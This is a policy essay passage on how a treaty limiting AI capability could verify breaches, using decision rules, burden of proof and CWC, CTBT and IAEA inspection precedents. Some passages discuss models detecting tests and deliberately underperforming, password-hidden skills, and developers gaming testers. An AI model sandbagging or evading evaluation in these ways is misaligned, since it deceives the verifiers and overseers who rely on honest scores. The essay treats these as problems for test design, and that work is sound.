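JCGM 106, which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology published in 2012, is measurement scientists' standard guide to judging results that fall near a limit. Its central idea is the decision rule, which is fixed in advance and turns an uncertain measurement into a verdict. The simplest rule treats every score as exact. Under that rule, a model that can do exactly half of the pool, and so has not crossed the threshold, would score above 50% almost half the time. To prevent such false accusations, the guide recommends a guard band, a margin between the legal limit and the result that triggers a penalty. It gives the example of traffic police, who issue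 a speeding ticket only when the radar reading is far enough above the limit to make a real offence very likely.

For the treaty, the rule could be that the one-sided 95% lower bound must exceed 50%. The tester calculates this bound by subtracting 1.645 standard errors from the score. On 200 tasks, a score of 58% has a lower bound of 52.3% and passes, while a score of 55% has a lower bound of 49.2% and fails. The guard band is about 6 points wide, so the accusing state needs at least 112 successes.

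The rule protects the accused state, but it misses some crossings. The table shows how likely a test is to establish a crossing, depending on how much of the pool the model can actually complete.

| True success rate across the pool | Chance of a finding with 200 tasks | Chance of a finding with 620 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (not crossed) | 5% | 5% |
| 52% | 14% | 26% |
| 55% | 42% | 80% |
| 58% | 74% | 99% |
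| 60% | 89% | over 99% |

A model with a true rate of 55% has crossed the threshold, but a test with 200 tasks will miss the crossing more often than not. A test with about 620 tasks has an 80% chance of establishing it. Cost is a weak reason to use fewer tasks. Even at $429 per attempt, the median cost of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs in the British cyber test, attempting each of the 620 tasks once would cost about $266,000. Writing that many good tasks and keeping them secret may be harder than funding the test.

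The same rule can also establish "not crossed". For that, the upper bound should fall below 50%, which takes 88 or fewer successes out of 200. The accused state's 92 successes give an upper bound of 51.8%, so the verdict on its own test is "not established", even though the state has been treating its 46% success rate as proof that the model is below the threshold.

How the institutes drew their tasks could decide the case, because these calculations assume that the tasks are independent. That is reasonable if each institute drew them one at a time and ran them separately. But suppose the pool consists of practice networks with five tasks each, and both institutes drew 40 whole networks. A model that succeeds at one task on a network probably has a better chance at the other four. If results on the same network have a correlation of 0.25, the 200 tasks carry only as much information as 100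 independent ones. The lower bound for the accusing state's 58% then drops to 49.9%, and its case fails. The gap between the institutes shrinks to 1.7 standard errors, which chance would produce about 9% of the time.

Repeated testing can also defeat the rule. If an accusing state runs the full test five times on a model whose true rate is exactly 50%, the chance of at least one passing score is 23%. The state should have to register each test before running it and disclose every result.

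The 95% level reflects a choice about which mistake is worse. States more worried about missing a crossing could put the guard band below the threshold and allow release only after a score of 44% or less. They could also retest any model that scores above 50% but require a score of 56% or more for a finding. Older treaties also had to deal with uncertain measurements, as when American officials used uncertain seismic estimates to accuse the Soviet Union of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests.

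These calculations account only for random variation in test results. No formula gives the chance that an answer leaked or a grader was lenient. The treaty needs a standard of proof in words for such questions, such as "more likely than not" or the stricter "clear and convincing evidence". It could reasonably set a lower standard for a retest than for a finding of breach.

### Failures and borrowed abilities

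Suppose a treaty instead banned any model that can take over a certain kind of network unaided. One properly supervised success would establish that ability, but no number of failures could rule it out. If a model fails 100 independent attempts out of 100, its true success rate could still be as high as 3% per attempt. At that success rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Even this calculation applies only to the tester's setup.

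A test can also be too easy to establish an upper limit on a model's ability. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks in the hope of finding such a limit quickly. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not establish the limit without writing harder tasks. METR still judged, based on the scores, past trends and information from Anthropic, that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

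Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues summarise, seems to hold the opposite view. He thinks that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but that one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model can answer biology questions without being able to help a novice build a weapon. But Righetti is discussing danger in the world, which ability on a test does not by itself establish. If a model can't do even the easy part of a dangerous job, its failure is reassuring, provided the tester made a serious effort. If a treaty sets its threshold by ability, the accusing state doesn't have to prove danger, so the drafters must choose tasks close enough to the real harm to justify a ban.

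The accused state's best objection to a high score is that its accuser's tools or further training supplied the ability. Experts can test this by giving the same tools to an older model that everyone agrees is below the threshold. If the older model also scores close to 58%, most of the ability comes from the tools. If it scores only 20%, the newer model is contributing a great deal. The British cyber test provides a real example of this comparison, since the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the network that both newer models broke into.

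If the accusing state trained the model further before testing it, the experts can train the older model in the same way and test both on tasks that neither has seen. They should also ask how much training the accusing state needed. If a few hundred dollars' worth raises the model's score from 46% to 58%, anyone with a copy of the weights could do the same, and it makes little practical difference whether the ability came from the model or the training. The objection that the training created the ability is much stronger if the weights are secured and the training cost millions. A ban on all further training would go too far, because auditors may need to train a model to recover abilities that its developer has deliberately hidden. The treaty could allow training that removes refusals or restores hidden skills, forbid training on the pool or close copies of it, and require the tester to disclose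 any other training.

### Who has to prove it

When the evidence is inconclusive, the state that bears the burden of proof loses. A verdict of "not established" therefore leaves the model on the market if the burden is on the accusing state, and takes it off if the burden is on the accused state.

Putting the burden of proof on the accuser discourages governments from harassing a rival's companies with weak complaints. But it is hard on an accuser that can only buy access to the model like any customer, while the accused state has access to the weights, the logs and the engineers. If the accused state instead has to prove that its model did not cross the threshold, it can never fully rule out that a better test would have produced a higher score, so a rival could force a popular model off the market just by complaining. Nuclear safeguards provide a precedent for putting the burden on the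 accused state, since the IAEA's board can act when the agency is "not able to verify" that a state has not diverted nuclear material.

Others would put the burden of proof on the developer. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", and the IDAIS scientists also put the burden on them. Developers know their models best, though they also gain most from a low score. A treaty binds states rather than companies, so the accused state would have to impose the duty through its own law. There is also no settled view of what a developer should submit. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make structured, standardised safety claims that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify.

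Anthropic's risk reports are an early attempt, and the reviews of them show how much the burden of proof matters. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), conducted for METR in October, examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developer did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Yet they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Because the evidence neither showed a serious danger nor ruled one out, Anthropic would win if an accuser had to prove the danger and lose if the company had to disprove it.

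The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but no accusing state would accept those terms.

An earlier review gives a small example of missing evidence being treated as evidence of absence. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. Among other problems, Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a "no".

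Something close to the invented dispute happened in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This time METR had seen extensive private data, but still concluded only that a crossing was plausible. That would justify another test, but not a finding under a rule that requires 95% confidence.

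For a model already on the market, it is fairest to divide the burden of proof. The accusing state should first have to produce a passing score under the agreed test setup and hand over its records. The accused state should then have to identify a flaw that could explain the score, or open the model to a retest. If it does neither, the finding should stand. For an unreleased model, the developer should carry the burden from the start, because delaying release by a few weeks does less damage than releasing weights that no one can recall.

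In the invented case, 116 successes are enough for the first step if the tasks were independent and the accusing state followed the agreed setup. The accused state can't rebut that result with its own count of 92, because a weaker test would also produce a lower count. It will have to find a fault in the accusing state's test or let someone else test the model.

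## Lodging the complaint, reaching the model and testing it again

In the invented case, the accusing state has a passing score but only a customer's access to the model. That access isn't enough for a proper retest, because the treaty's clause concerns the model with its refusals removed, which the developer doesn't sell. Before anyone can run the retest, the accusing state has to lodge a complaint and the accused state has to give outsiders access to the model.

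### The complaint

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that doubts another's compliance can ask it for clarification. The convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* gives the other state ten days to reply with enough information to answer the concern and an explanation of how it does so. The requesting state can also send its request through the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing body of 41 member states. If the reply is inadequate, the Council may have the OPCW's Director-General assemble experts to examine the available information and report on the facts. If the concern is not resolved within 60 days, the requesting state can ask for a special session of all the member states. It may also skip these steps and demand an inspection at once.

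The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows 48 hours for a reply, according to the text in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996). The drafters had reason to set a short deadline, because some traces of an underground explosion fade within weeks. The treaty has not entered into force, so no state has used the procedure.

Ten days would suit the invented case. The clause allows four attempts of up to 48 hours at each task, so an institute that ran all its tasks side by side would finish within eight days. But ten days is too long to leave the evidence unprotected, because a developer can replace the model behind a website in minutes. Within a day of the complaint, the accused state should have to store an exact copy of the disputed version and give the secretariat its hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters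 the file.

The treaties also differ on what an accuser must show. The chemical convention requires "all appropriate information" behind the concern, which leaves the accuser a lot of discretion. A request under the test-ban treaty must rest on data from the treaty's own monitoring stations, on technical information that states have lawfully collected themselves, or on both, so a defector's story would not be enough. To discourage abuse, the chemical convention's Council can consider charging the accuser for a baseless inspection. According to the CTBTO's text of the test-ban treaty, that treaty's Council can suspend an abusive accuser's right to request inspections or to sit on the Council.

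An AI treaty can apply the stricter rule to models on public sale. In arms control, an accuser often can't show its best evidence without exposing a spy or the abilities of a satellite. In the invented case, the accusing state can hand over all its evidence: the logs of all 200 tasks, the settings, and proof that it registered the test beforehand. The accused state will then see those tasks, so nobody should use them again.

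The same rule would block every complaint about a secret model, because no outsider could have tested the model. In such cases, documents or a whistleblower's testimony should be enough to require an answer and a test, but not enough for a finding.

### Who can stop an inspection

If the reply does not settle the matter, the accuser can request a challenge inspection, in which OPCW staff inspect a site in another state. That state may get only 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border. A divided council has opposite effects under the two treaties.

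| | Chemical challenge inspection | Nuclear-test inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the council | 41 | 51 |
| Votes that decide it | 31 against, to stop it | 30 in favour, to start it |
| Time for the vote | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| An abstention helps | The accusing state | The accused state |

Neither the accuser nor the accused votes in either case. The Executive Council under the Chemical Weapons Convention may stop an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope.

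Suppose the invented treaty has a council of 51 members, of whom 24 support an inspection, 15 oppose it and 12 abstain. The request would fail under the test-ban rule, six votes short of the 30 it needs. Under the chemical rule, the inspection would go ahead, because opponents would need 39 votes to stop it.

The test-ban treaty gives inspectors more latitude once they have arrived. They send a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of the whole council votes to end it, but they need a separate majority vote to drill. An AI treaty could similarly let the standard test go ahead unless a large majority voted to stop it, and require the council's approval for anything more intrusive, such as a search of the developer's training records.

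Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, called the challenge inspection the convention's most significant feature. No state has ever requested one, even over Syria, where the OPCW sent investigators under other arrangements.

The voting rule strongly favours the accuser, so it can't be the reason. But the rule only matters once a state is willing to accuse another, and doing so carries several risks. The accused may remove the evidence before the inspectors arrive, and an inspection that finds nothing will embarrass the accuser and seem to clear the accused. The accused or its allies may also retaliate, through trade or by demanding an inspection of the accuser's own factories. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari observe in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that states don't invoke challenge inspections when a great power protects the violator. Even if a great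 power can't find the 31 votes needed to block an inspection, it can punish a smaller country for requesting one.

A state that complains about an AI model would run less risk of finding nothing, because it can test a model on sale before it complains. But it would be just as exposed to retaliation. A country whose hospitals and offices run on American or Chinese models would hesitate to accuse either supplier.

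An international secretariat can also make the request itself, as the IAEA did in 1993. North Korea had declared separating a small amount of plutonium once. The agency's analysis of samples suggested it had done so several times, and American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste. In February the agency's head, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection, which covers places outside the agency's routine visits. North Korea refused, calling the sites military, and in March announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It later suspended its withdrawal, but the special inspection never took place.

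The right to inspect did not get inspectors in, even when backed by laboratory results and photographs, but it did allow the agency's board to rule on the refusal. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, that a treaty can treat a refusal as a sign of a violation or define it as a violation in itself. That fits the division of the burden of proof suggested earlier, under which a finding stands if the accused state neither explains a passing score nor allows a retest. The accused state could still leave the treaty, as North Korea threatened to do.

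### Triggers that need no accuser

Andersson Sundén and his co-authors want some inspections to begin without an accusation. They used a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Treaties between two states use the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time and an institution's inspectors 4.9% of the time. Treaties with many members use an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time. Institutional inspectors also use remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of the parties' own inspectors.

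Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore argue for a new AI inspectorate that continuously monitors data such as electricity use, chip exports and patterns in cloud computing use. An anomaly would automatically trigger an inspection. The database supports the part about institutions and monitoring fairly well, at least as a description of what states have agreed to before, but it doesn't show that automatic triggers work. That proposal rests on the researchers' argument about patrons and came out of a two-day research event.

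In the invented case, a routine test would be a better trigger than a computing anomaly. The secretariat could run 200 tasks on every major model at release, and any score above 50% would lead to a full retest without a complaint or a vote. A computing anomaly might reveal a secret training run, but the disputed model is already on sale, and its electricity use won't show whether it can complete half of the tasks in the pool.

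If a model can really complete 55% of the pool, this trigger would catch it about 91% of the time, compared with 42% under the stricter rule for a finding. It would also cause some unnecessary retests. A model with a true rate of 45% would set off the trigger about 7% of the time, and one at exactly 50% would do so nearly half the time. That seems acceptable if a retest is all that follows. The trigger also means that no government has to make the accusation.

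### Testing a model without taking it away

A company that has spent billions on a model won't send its weights to a foreign laboratory, and the laboratory won't share its secret test tasks with the company. The testers must still be sure that they are testing the right model.

Ordinary remote access is good enough for a complaint but not for the retest. It solves the company's problem, since the weights stay where they are, and anyone can buy it, as the accusing state presumably did. But Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer might recognise testers by their prompts or internet addresses and arrange for a better result. Testers could use accounts that look like ordinary customers', but they would still get a model that refuses many cyber tasks.

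If the weights are public, it is fairly easy to prove that the tested model is the disputed one, because anyone can compute the hash of the published file. For a closed model, the testers also need evidence that customers receive the model with that hash. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that the chips compute and sign the hash, both during the test and in everyday service. They estimate that this would take one to four years to develop. A simpler check is to give the public service and the tested copy the same practice tasks and see whether the results are similar.

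Removing the refusals complicates this, because the altered model has a different hash. The testers could check the original and then make the change themselves. Otherwise they would need a secure record of every change between the two versions, and Scher and Thiergart think existing attempts at such records are not yet secure enough.

A secure enclave is meant to hide each side's secrets from the other. It is a protected part of a computer where only a program that both sides have approved can read their data. Chip makers already sell versions. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Falcon, Wagh and colleagues, describes a small trial in 2024 in which staff from Anthropic and the British institute tested the idea. They used GPT-2, an old public model, so neither side risked anything.

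In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced the first test of this kind on a company's own closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The testers were Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, a research institute for AI evaluation. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers never saw the weights, and Google could not see their prompts or the model's responses.

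This is progress, and the sealed questions would suit a treaty well. But the enclaves ran on Google's own cloud. A similar arrangement in a dispute between states would mean testing the accused state's model on its own machines, so the test's security would depend on whether the chips could resist tampering by their owner. That is doubtful. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security technologies in 2020, and that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in comparable Intel and AMD products in 2024. Scher and Thiergart add that Nvidia did not design its version to withstand advanced physical attacks. A cyber test is also harder to seal than a list of prompts, since the model needs a practice network and tools for up to two days.

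The alternative is a data centre that both sides have checked. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the testers supply and run the computers, so they can trust the machines. People trusted by the accused state control the surrounding room. They block radio signals, watch the cables and search everyone who leaves, so the developer can trust that its weights will stay inside.

The developer would also limit what the centre releases. A pass or a fail for each of 620 tasks is only 620 bits, or less than 80 bytes. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each is more than ten billion times larger, so nobody could smuggle it out in the results.

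With only a list of passes and fails, the states could not check the results. The accused state will want to know why a particular task counted as a success. The centre should therefore keep the full logs on site, where experts from both sides can read them once the testing is over.

No one has built such a centre, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists it as an open engineering problem. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose checking rules on AI computing through a mutually verified data centre and special hardware in ordinary data centres. They judge that states could not verify such rules today but could after five years of serious effort. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a Safe AI Forum paper by Chinese and Western researchers, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) find that some mechanisms are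 more mature than others and that mutually acceptable arrangements will need more research and testing.

These forecasts are a little too pessimistic for the invented case. The Oxford and RAND reports mostly concern a much larger job, which includes showing that a state has no secret computing it could use to break the rules. Retesting one model that is already on sale does not require that proof, but it does require one secure room with enough chips to run the model many times. Proposals such as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which would record the data traffic of whole clusters, matter more for finding undeclared models.

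If a dispute broke out next month, the testers would have to go to the developer. Scher and Thiergart stress that giving inspectors more access can often make up for missing technology. The laboratories' staff could load the model on the developer's machines, compute its hash with their own equipment and watch the runs. The developer would probably see the tasks, which is tolerable if they are new and the secretariat retires them afterwards. The accused side would still own the machines, so a low score from the visit would deserve less trust than a high one.

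### How chemists handle a disputed sample

The convention's Verification Annex requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse any sample that OPCW inspectors send away. The inspected state may keep part of every sample or take a duplicate, so it can check the result itself. The inspectors seal the samples and record everyone who handles them.

To become designated, a laboratory has to pass proficiency tests in which it identifies chemicals in samples sent by the OPCW within a fixed time. It needs at least two As and a B in three consecutive tests, and it has to keep taking part to stay on the list. A laboratory fails the test if it reports a chemical that isn't there, which is sensible because a false report could start an international crisis.

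The IAEA has a similar network for nuclear material. Its inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths that pick up tiny particles of uranium or plutonium. The agency sends duplicates to laboratories in several countries under code numbers, so analysts don't know whose facility a cloth came from. It also slips in samples whose contents it already knows.

AI laboratories could take proficiency tests too. The secretariat would send each one several models without saying which is which. One model would have a well-established score on a set of practice tasks. Another would have a strong cyber skill hidden behind a password, which a good laboratory would recover. A third would have memorised the answers to some tasks, and a laboratory that gave it a high score would fail. These tests would show which laboratories can draw out a model's abilities before anyone has a stake in the result.

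Designated laboratories would also ease a staffing problem. Andersson Sundén and his co-authors estimate that inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A secretariat would struggle to hire many of those engineers. It could more easily keep a small staff and pay experts at universities and national institutes for a few weeks of work.

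### Retesting the model in the invented case

With these pieces, the retest could run as follows:

1. The secretariat picks two designated laboratories outside both states. Each state may reject one candidate without giving a reason.
2. The laboratories check the model's hash, remove the refusals and publish their method, including the exact rule for a verdict.
3. Each state submits its best prompts and settings. The laboratories try them all on practice tasks and choose whichever score highest.
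4. Both laboratories run the same 620 new tasks from the pool, with the chosen settings and the treaty's limits on time, money and attempts. They also run an older model that everyone agrees is below the threshold.
5. Each laboratory applies the 95% rule to its own count. On 620 tasks, a crossing requires at least 331 successes, or about 53%.
6. The secretariat sends both states a draft report, attaches their comments and circulates everything to the treaty's members.

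The practice tasks in step 3 prevent two kinds of cheating. The accused state can't lower the score by submitting weak prompts, because the laboratories will use the accuser's prompts if those work better. The accusing state can't submit 50 sets of prompts and keep the luckiest result, because the laboratories test the winning set on tasks that weren't used to select it. Testing the older model in step 4 addresses the objection that the score came from the software rather than the disputed model.

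Giving both laboratories the same tasks is like splitting a sample, and it makes disagreements much easier to detect. Suppose that on 100 tasks, one laboratory records 58 successes and the other 46. If they had run different tasks, chance would produce a gap that large about 9% of the time. If they ran the same tasks, the experts can compare the results task by task. Suppose the results differ on 20 tasks, with the first laboratory succeeding on 16 of them and the second on the other 4. Chance would produce so uneven a split only about 1% of the time. The two setups must differ in some way, and the experts can use those 20 tasks to find out how.

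The states should also agree beforehand on how to combine the results. One genuine success shows that the model can do a task, but counting a task as complete if either laboratory succeeded would give the model eight attempts where the treaty allows four. For the mix of tasks assumed earlier, this would raise the expected score from 58% to 65%.

Requiring each of the two laboratories to establish separately that the model has crossed the threshold is fairer, but it makes the test stricter. A model with a true success rate of 55% has an 80% chance of reaching 331 successes in one laboratory, but a chance of between 64% and 80% of doing so in both. If only one laboratory establishes a crossing, a third laboratory should run the same tasks and the majority should decide.

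At $500 an attempt, the two laboratories together could spend at most about $2.5 million on the disputed model. That is a lot for a university but very little for two governments in a serious dispute.

The last step borrows from both treaties. Under the test-ban treaty, the inspected state has 48 hours to comment on a draft report, and the Director-General must attach the state's comments. A chemical inspection report must include an assessment of how much access and cooperation the team received. The laboratories' scientists should be able to dissent too, but anyone who dissents should identify a particular choice and explain how it affects the count.

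Suppose both laboratories record 350 successes, or 56%, and the accused state then shows that the grading software for 30 of the tasks accepted any answer. If the laboratories drop those tasks, the model has 320 successes out of 590, and the crossing still stands. If they count them as failures, it has 320 out of 620, and the case fails. They should drop them, because a broken grader provides no evidence of whether the model could do the task. The method in step 2 should include this rule, since after the runs each state will prefer whichever rule helps its side.

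The comparison with chemistry fails when both laboratories report a low score. Two halves of a chemical sample behave the same way in any laboratory, whereas a model may detect that it is being tested and deliberately perform below its ability. If it detects one laboratory's test, it will probably detect the other's, so agreement between the laboratories rules out a careless technician but not deliberate underperformance on both tests. Chemists can also state how small a trace their instruments would have detected, but AI testers have no such figure for a hidden skill. Scher and Thiergart suspect that for sufficiently advanced systems it may be impossible to prove that testers have drawn out the full ability.

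The laboratories can train the model further on practice tasks to recover hidden skills, and compare its work under test with its work for ordinary customers. If the score stays low, the model should stay on the market, because a state can't wait forever for a perfect test. But the secretariat should keep the hash, and the accused state should have to keep the sealed copy. Unlike chemical samples, which decay and get used up in testing, the stored model will be the same in two years, when the testers may have better methods.

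## How the IAEA Board rules on contested nuclear findings

Once the two laboratories in the invented case have sent in their counts, somebody has to turn those counts into a finding. At the IAEA, inspectors measure and report, and the governments of the 35 states on the Board of Governors vote on what to conclude from the reports.

### From the inspector to the Security Council

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who sends the report to the Board. If the Board finds that non-compliance has occurred, it must call on the state to remedy it at once, and it must report the matter to all the agency's members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still does nothing, the Board can cut off the agency's technical help and ask for the return of equipment, but sanctions are a matter for the Security Council.

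The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes this procedure as automatic in theory, because the Statute attaches the word "shall" to each step. In practice, much depends on the word "finds", because the Statute doesn't set a standard of proof or a deadline for a vote. Alvira points out in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* that there is also no agreed definition of non-compliance. She thinks the Board has avoided writing one to leave itself room for unusual cases.

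The IAEA Board can make a finding by a simple majority of the members present and voting, and abstentions count for neither side. If the council of 51 from the inspection example voted 24 in favour and 15 against, with 12 abstaining, that would be enough to establish a breach under the IAEA's rule, but not enough even to start an inspection under the test-ban treaty's rule.

The outgoing Board reserves some seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and the agency's full membership elects the rest. An AI council built this way would always include the United States and China. Under the Statute, a member loses its vote if it is two years behind on its payments, but not if it is accused of a violation.

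### "Not able to verify"

Most states accept nuclear inspections under agreements that follow INFCIRC/153, a model text from the early 1970s reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Under paragraph 30, the inspectors' technical conclusion is the amount of nuclear material unaccounted for, with its margin of error, and no decision rule converts that amount into a verdict.

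Paragraph 19 sets a different test, which lets the Board act if it concludes that the agency is "not able to verify" that all of the state's nuclear material has stayed out of weapons. A gap in the records that the state has failed to close is therefore enough, and the Board doesn't have to prove that a weapons programme exists or that any material went missing. The paragraph protects the state a little, because the Board must consider how much assurance the inspections have already provided and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it.

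The two texts also differ on whether the Board has to report to the Security Council. It "shall" report after a finding of non-compliance, which means that the state broke its obligations, but it "may" report after a finding that the agency is not able to verify what happened to the material.

In an AI treaty, a clause like paragraph 19 would put the burden of proof on the accused state. On the 620-task retest, 331 or more successes establish that the model crossed the threshold, and 289 or fewer establish that it did not. If the model scored 300, which is below half, the secretariat still could not verify that it was under the threshold, so the accused state would lose. A model that can complete 45% of the task pool would score between the two cut-offs about one time in five.

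The clause is fairer for uranium than for AI models because inspectors can weigh uranium, so a state that keeps good records and gives them access can expect to close the gap. Nobody can take an inventory of a model's hidden skills, and a strict secretariat could claim that almost any model might have abilities that testing did not reveal. An AI treaty should therefore limit the clause to gaps that the accused state created, for example by refusing the retest or deleting the disputed version. The finding should also state that it does not establish a crossing.

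### No appeal to arbitrators

If a state and the agency disagree about how to apply their agreement, paragraph 22 lets either side demand arbitration. Each side picks one arbitrator, and those two pick a chairman. If a place is still empty after 30 days, either side can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to fill it. The tribunal's decisions bind both sides. But the paragraph excludes any dispute about a finding under paragraph 19 or what the Board does as a result. A state could go to arbitration over who pays for extra samples, but not over whether the agency was able to verify its uranium.

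The model text gives no reason for this. The obvious one is speed, since a state could build a bomb during arbitration. Paragraph 18 fits that explanation, because it lets the Board demand urgent action even when a dispute procedure is under way.

The exclusion from arbitration mentions only findings under paragraph 19, so a state might argue that it can still take a finding of non-compliance under the Statute to arbitration. That argument does little for the state if the Board makes both findings at once, because the paragraph 19 finding can't be arbitrated and is enough on its own for a report to the Security Council.

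Copying paragraph 22's bar on review would be a mistake for an AI threshold. If the council accepted a count spoiled by a broken grader, like the one in the retest, the accused state would have no way to appeal the error. Urgency is a good reason to act before a review but a poor reason to forbid one, because the council could order the model off the market while outside experts spent a few weeks checking the count.

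### Iran's first case

In November 2003 the Director General reported that Iran had hidden uranium enrichment and other nuclear work from inspectors for many years. He had so far found no evidence that the work was part of a weapons programme. The Board deplored the breaches but made no finding of non-compliance, while Britain, France and Germany negotiated a suspension of enrichment.

Iran resumed converting uranium in August 2005. On 24 September the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. The resolution based this finding on the breaches in the November 2003 report, so the Board had held the evidence for nearly two years, and only the diplomacy had changed. The Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council until 4 February 2006, when it voted to do so by 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions.

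This time, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Security Council responded to the report by ordering Iran to halt certain nuclear activities, and it imposed sanctions when Iran did not comply. The 2015 nuclear deal suspended those sanctions, and that December the Board closed its inquiry into Iran's past work.

Some lawyers thought the agency had overreached. Arms Control Law's *The IAEA Applies Incorrect Standards, Exceeding its Legal Mandate* (2012) argues that the agency could lawfully judge only whether Iran had diverted declared material, and that Iran was in full compliance by this standard. Paragraph 2 of the model agreement seems to contradict this, because it gives the agency the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards (its accounting and inspections) cover "all" nuclear material in peaceful activities. A state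 could also evade the narrower rule by declaring nothing. Drafters of an AI treaty could avoid this dispute by stating that the threshold also applies to undeclared AI models.

### The inspectors' report and the vote of June 2025

The second case began in 2019 and 2020, when inspectors took samples at three places that Iran had never declared as nuclear sites and found man-made uranium particles at each. On 9 June 2025 the Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that Iran had either not answered the agency's questions or not answered them credibly, and had tried to clean up the sites (*IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*).

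The agency concluded that the three sites were part of an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. It could not tell whether the related material was still outside its control. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, trace part of the problem to about 10 kilograms of undeclared uranium metal, some of which remained missing. They wanted the Board to refer Iran to the Security Council, but their account of the missing metal agrees with the agency's.

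Grossi did not report that Iran was building a bomb. Shortly after the vote, he told CNN that the agency did not have "any proof of a systematic effort" to make one, according to DefenseMirror's *IAEA Chief Admits No Evidence of Iranian Nuclear Weapons* (2025). He also did not use the word "non-compliance" in his account of Iran to the Board, though he did say that Iran's refusal to give early notice of new facilities was contrary to its legal obligations. The inspectors' role is therefore mostly technical but includes some legal judgment.

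On 12 June 2025, the member states on the Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 constituted non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, in a resolution published as IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). They also found that the agency was not able to verify that there had been no diversion of nuclear material. UN Geneva's *Atomic watchdog says Iran not complying with nuclear safeguards* gives the vote as 19 for, 3 against and 11 abstaining. China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). The Board again put off reporting the matter to the Security Council.

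Iran had already answered the inspectors' report in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran said that it had declared all its nuclear material, that there was no evidence of diversion to military use, and that the Board had closed these matters in 2015. It blamed the uranium particles on sabotage and objected that the agency had relied on documents and photographs from Israel, which Iran called its arch enemy.

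The objection to Israeli evidence has some force against the agency's account of what Iran did in 2003, but much less against the uranium particles, which the agency's own inspectors collected. Iran did not deny that the particles were there. The closure in 2015 is also a weak defence, because the inspectors took the samples years later. Both sides accepted the measurement and disagreed about the explanation. Similarly, a state accused over an AI model might admit that the model completed 116 tasks but attribute the result to the accuser's tools. A test on an older model can check that claim, but no such experiment could show how the uranium got there.

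### The attacks and the referral

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the day after the vote, and the United States joined in. Alvira cites reports that Israel timed its strikes to follow the resolution and used it to justify the war. She stresses that a finding of non-compliance does not confirm a secret weapons programme. Few people who hear that a state was "found in breach" will check which duty it breached, and an AI council should expect people to treat its own findings the same way.

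Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which pulled out its inspectors for their safety. The agency then also lost track of material Iran had declared, including an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade.

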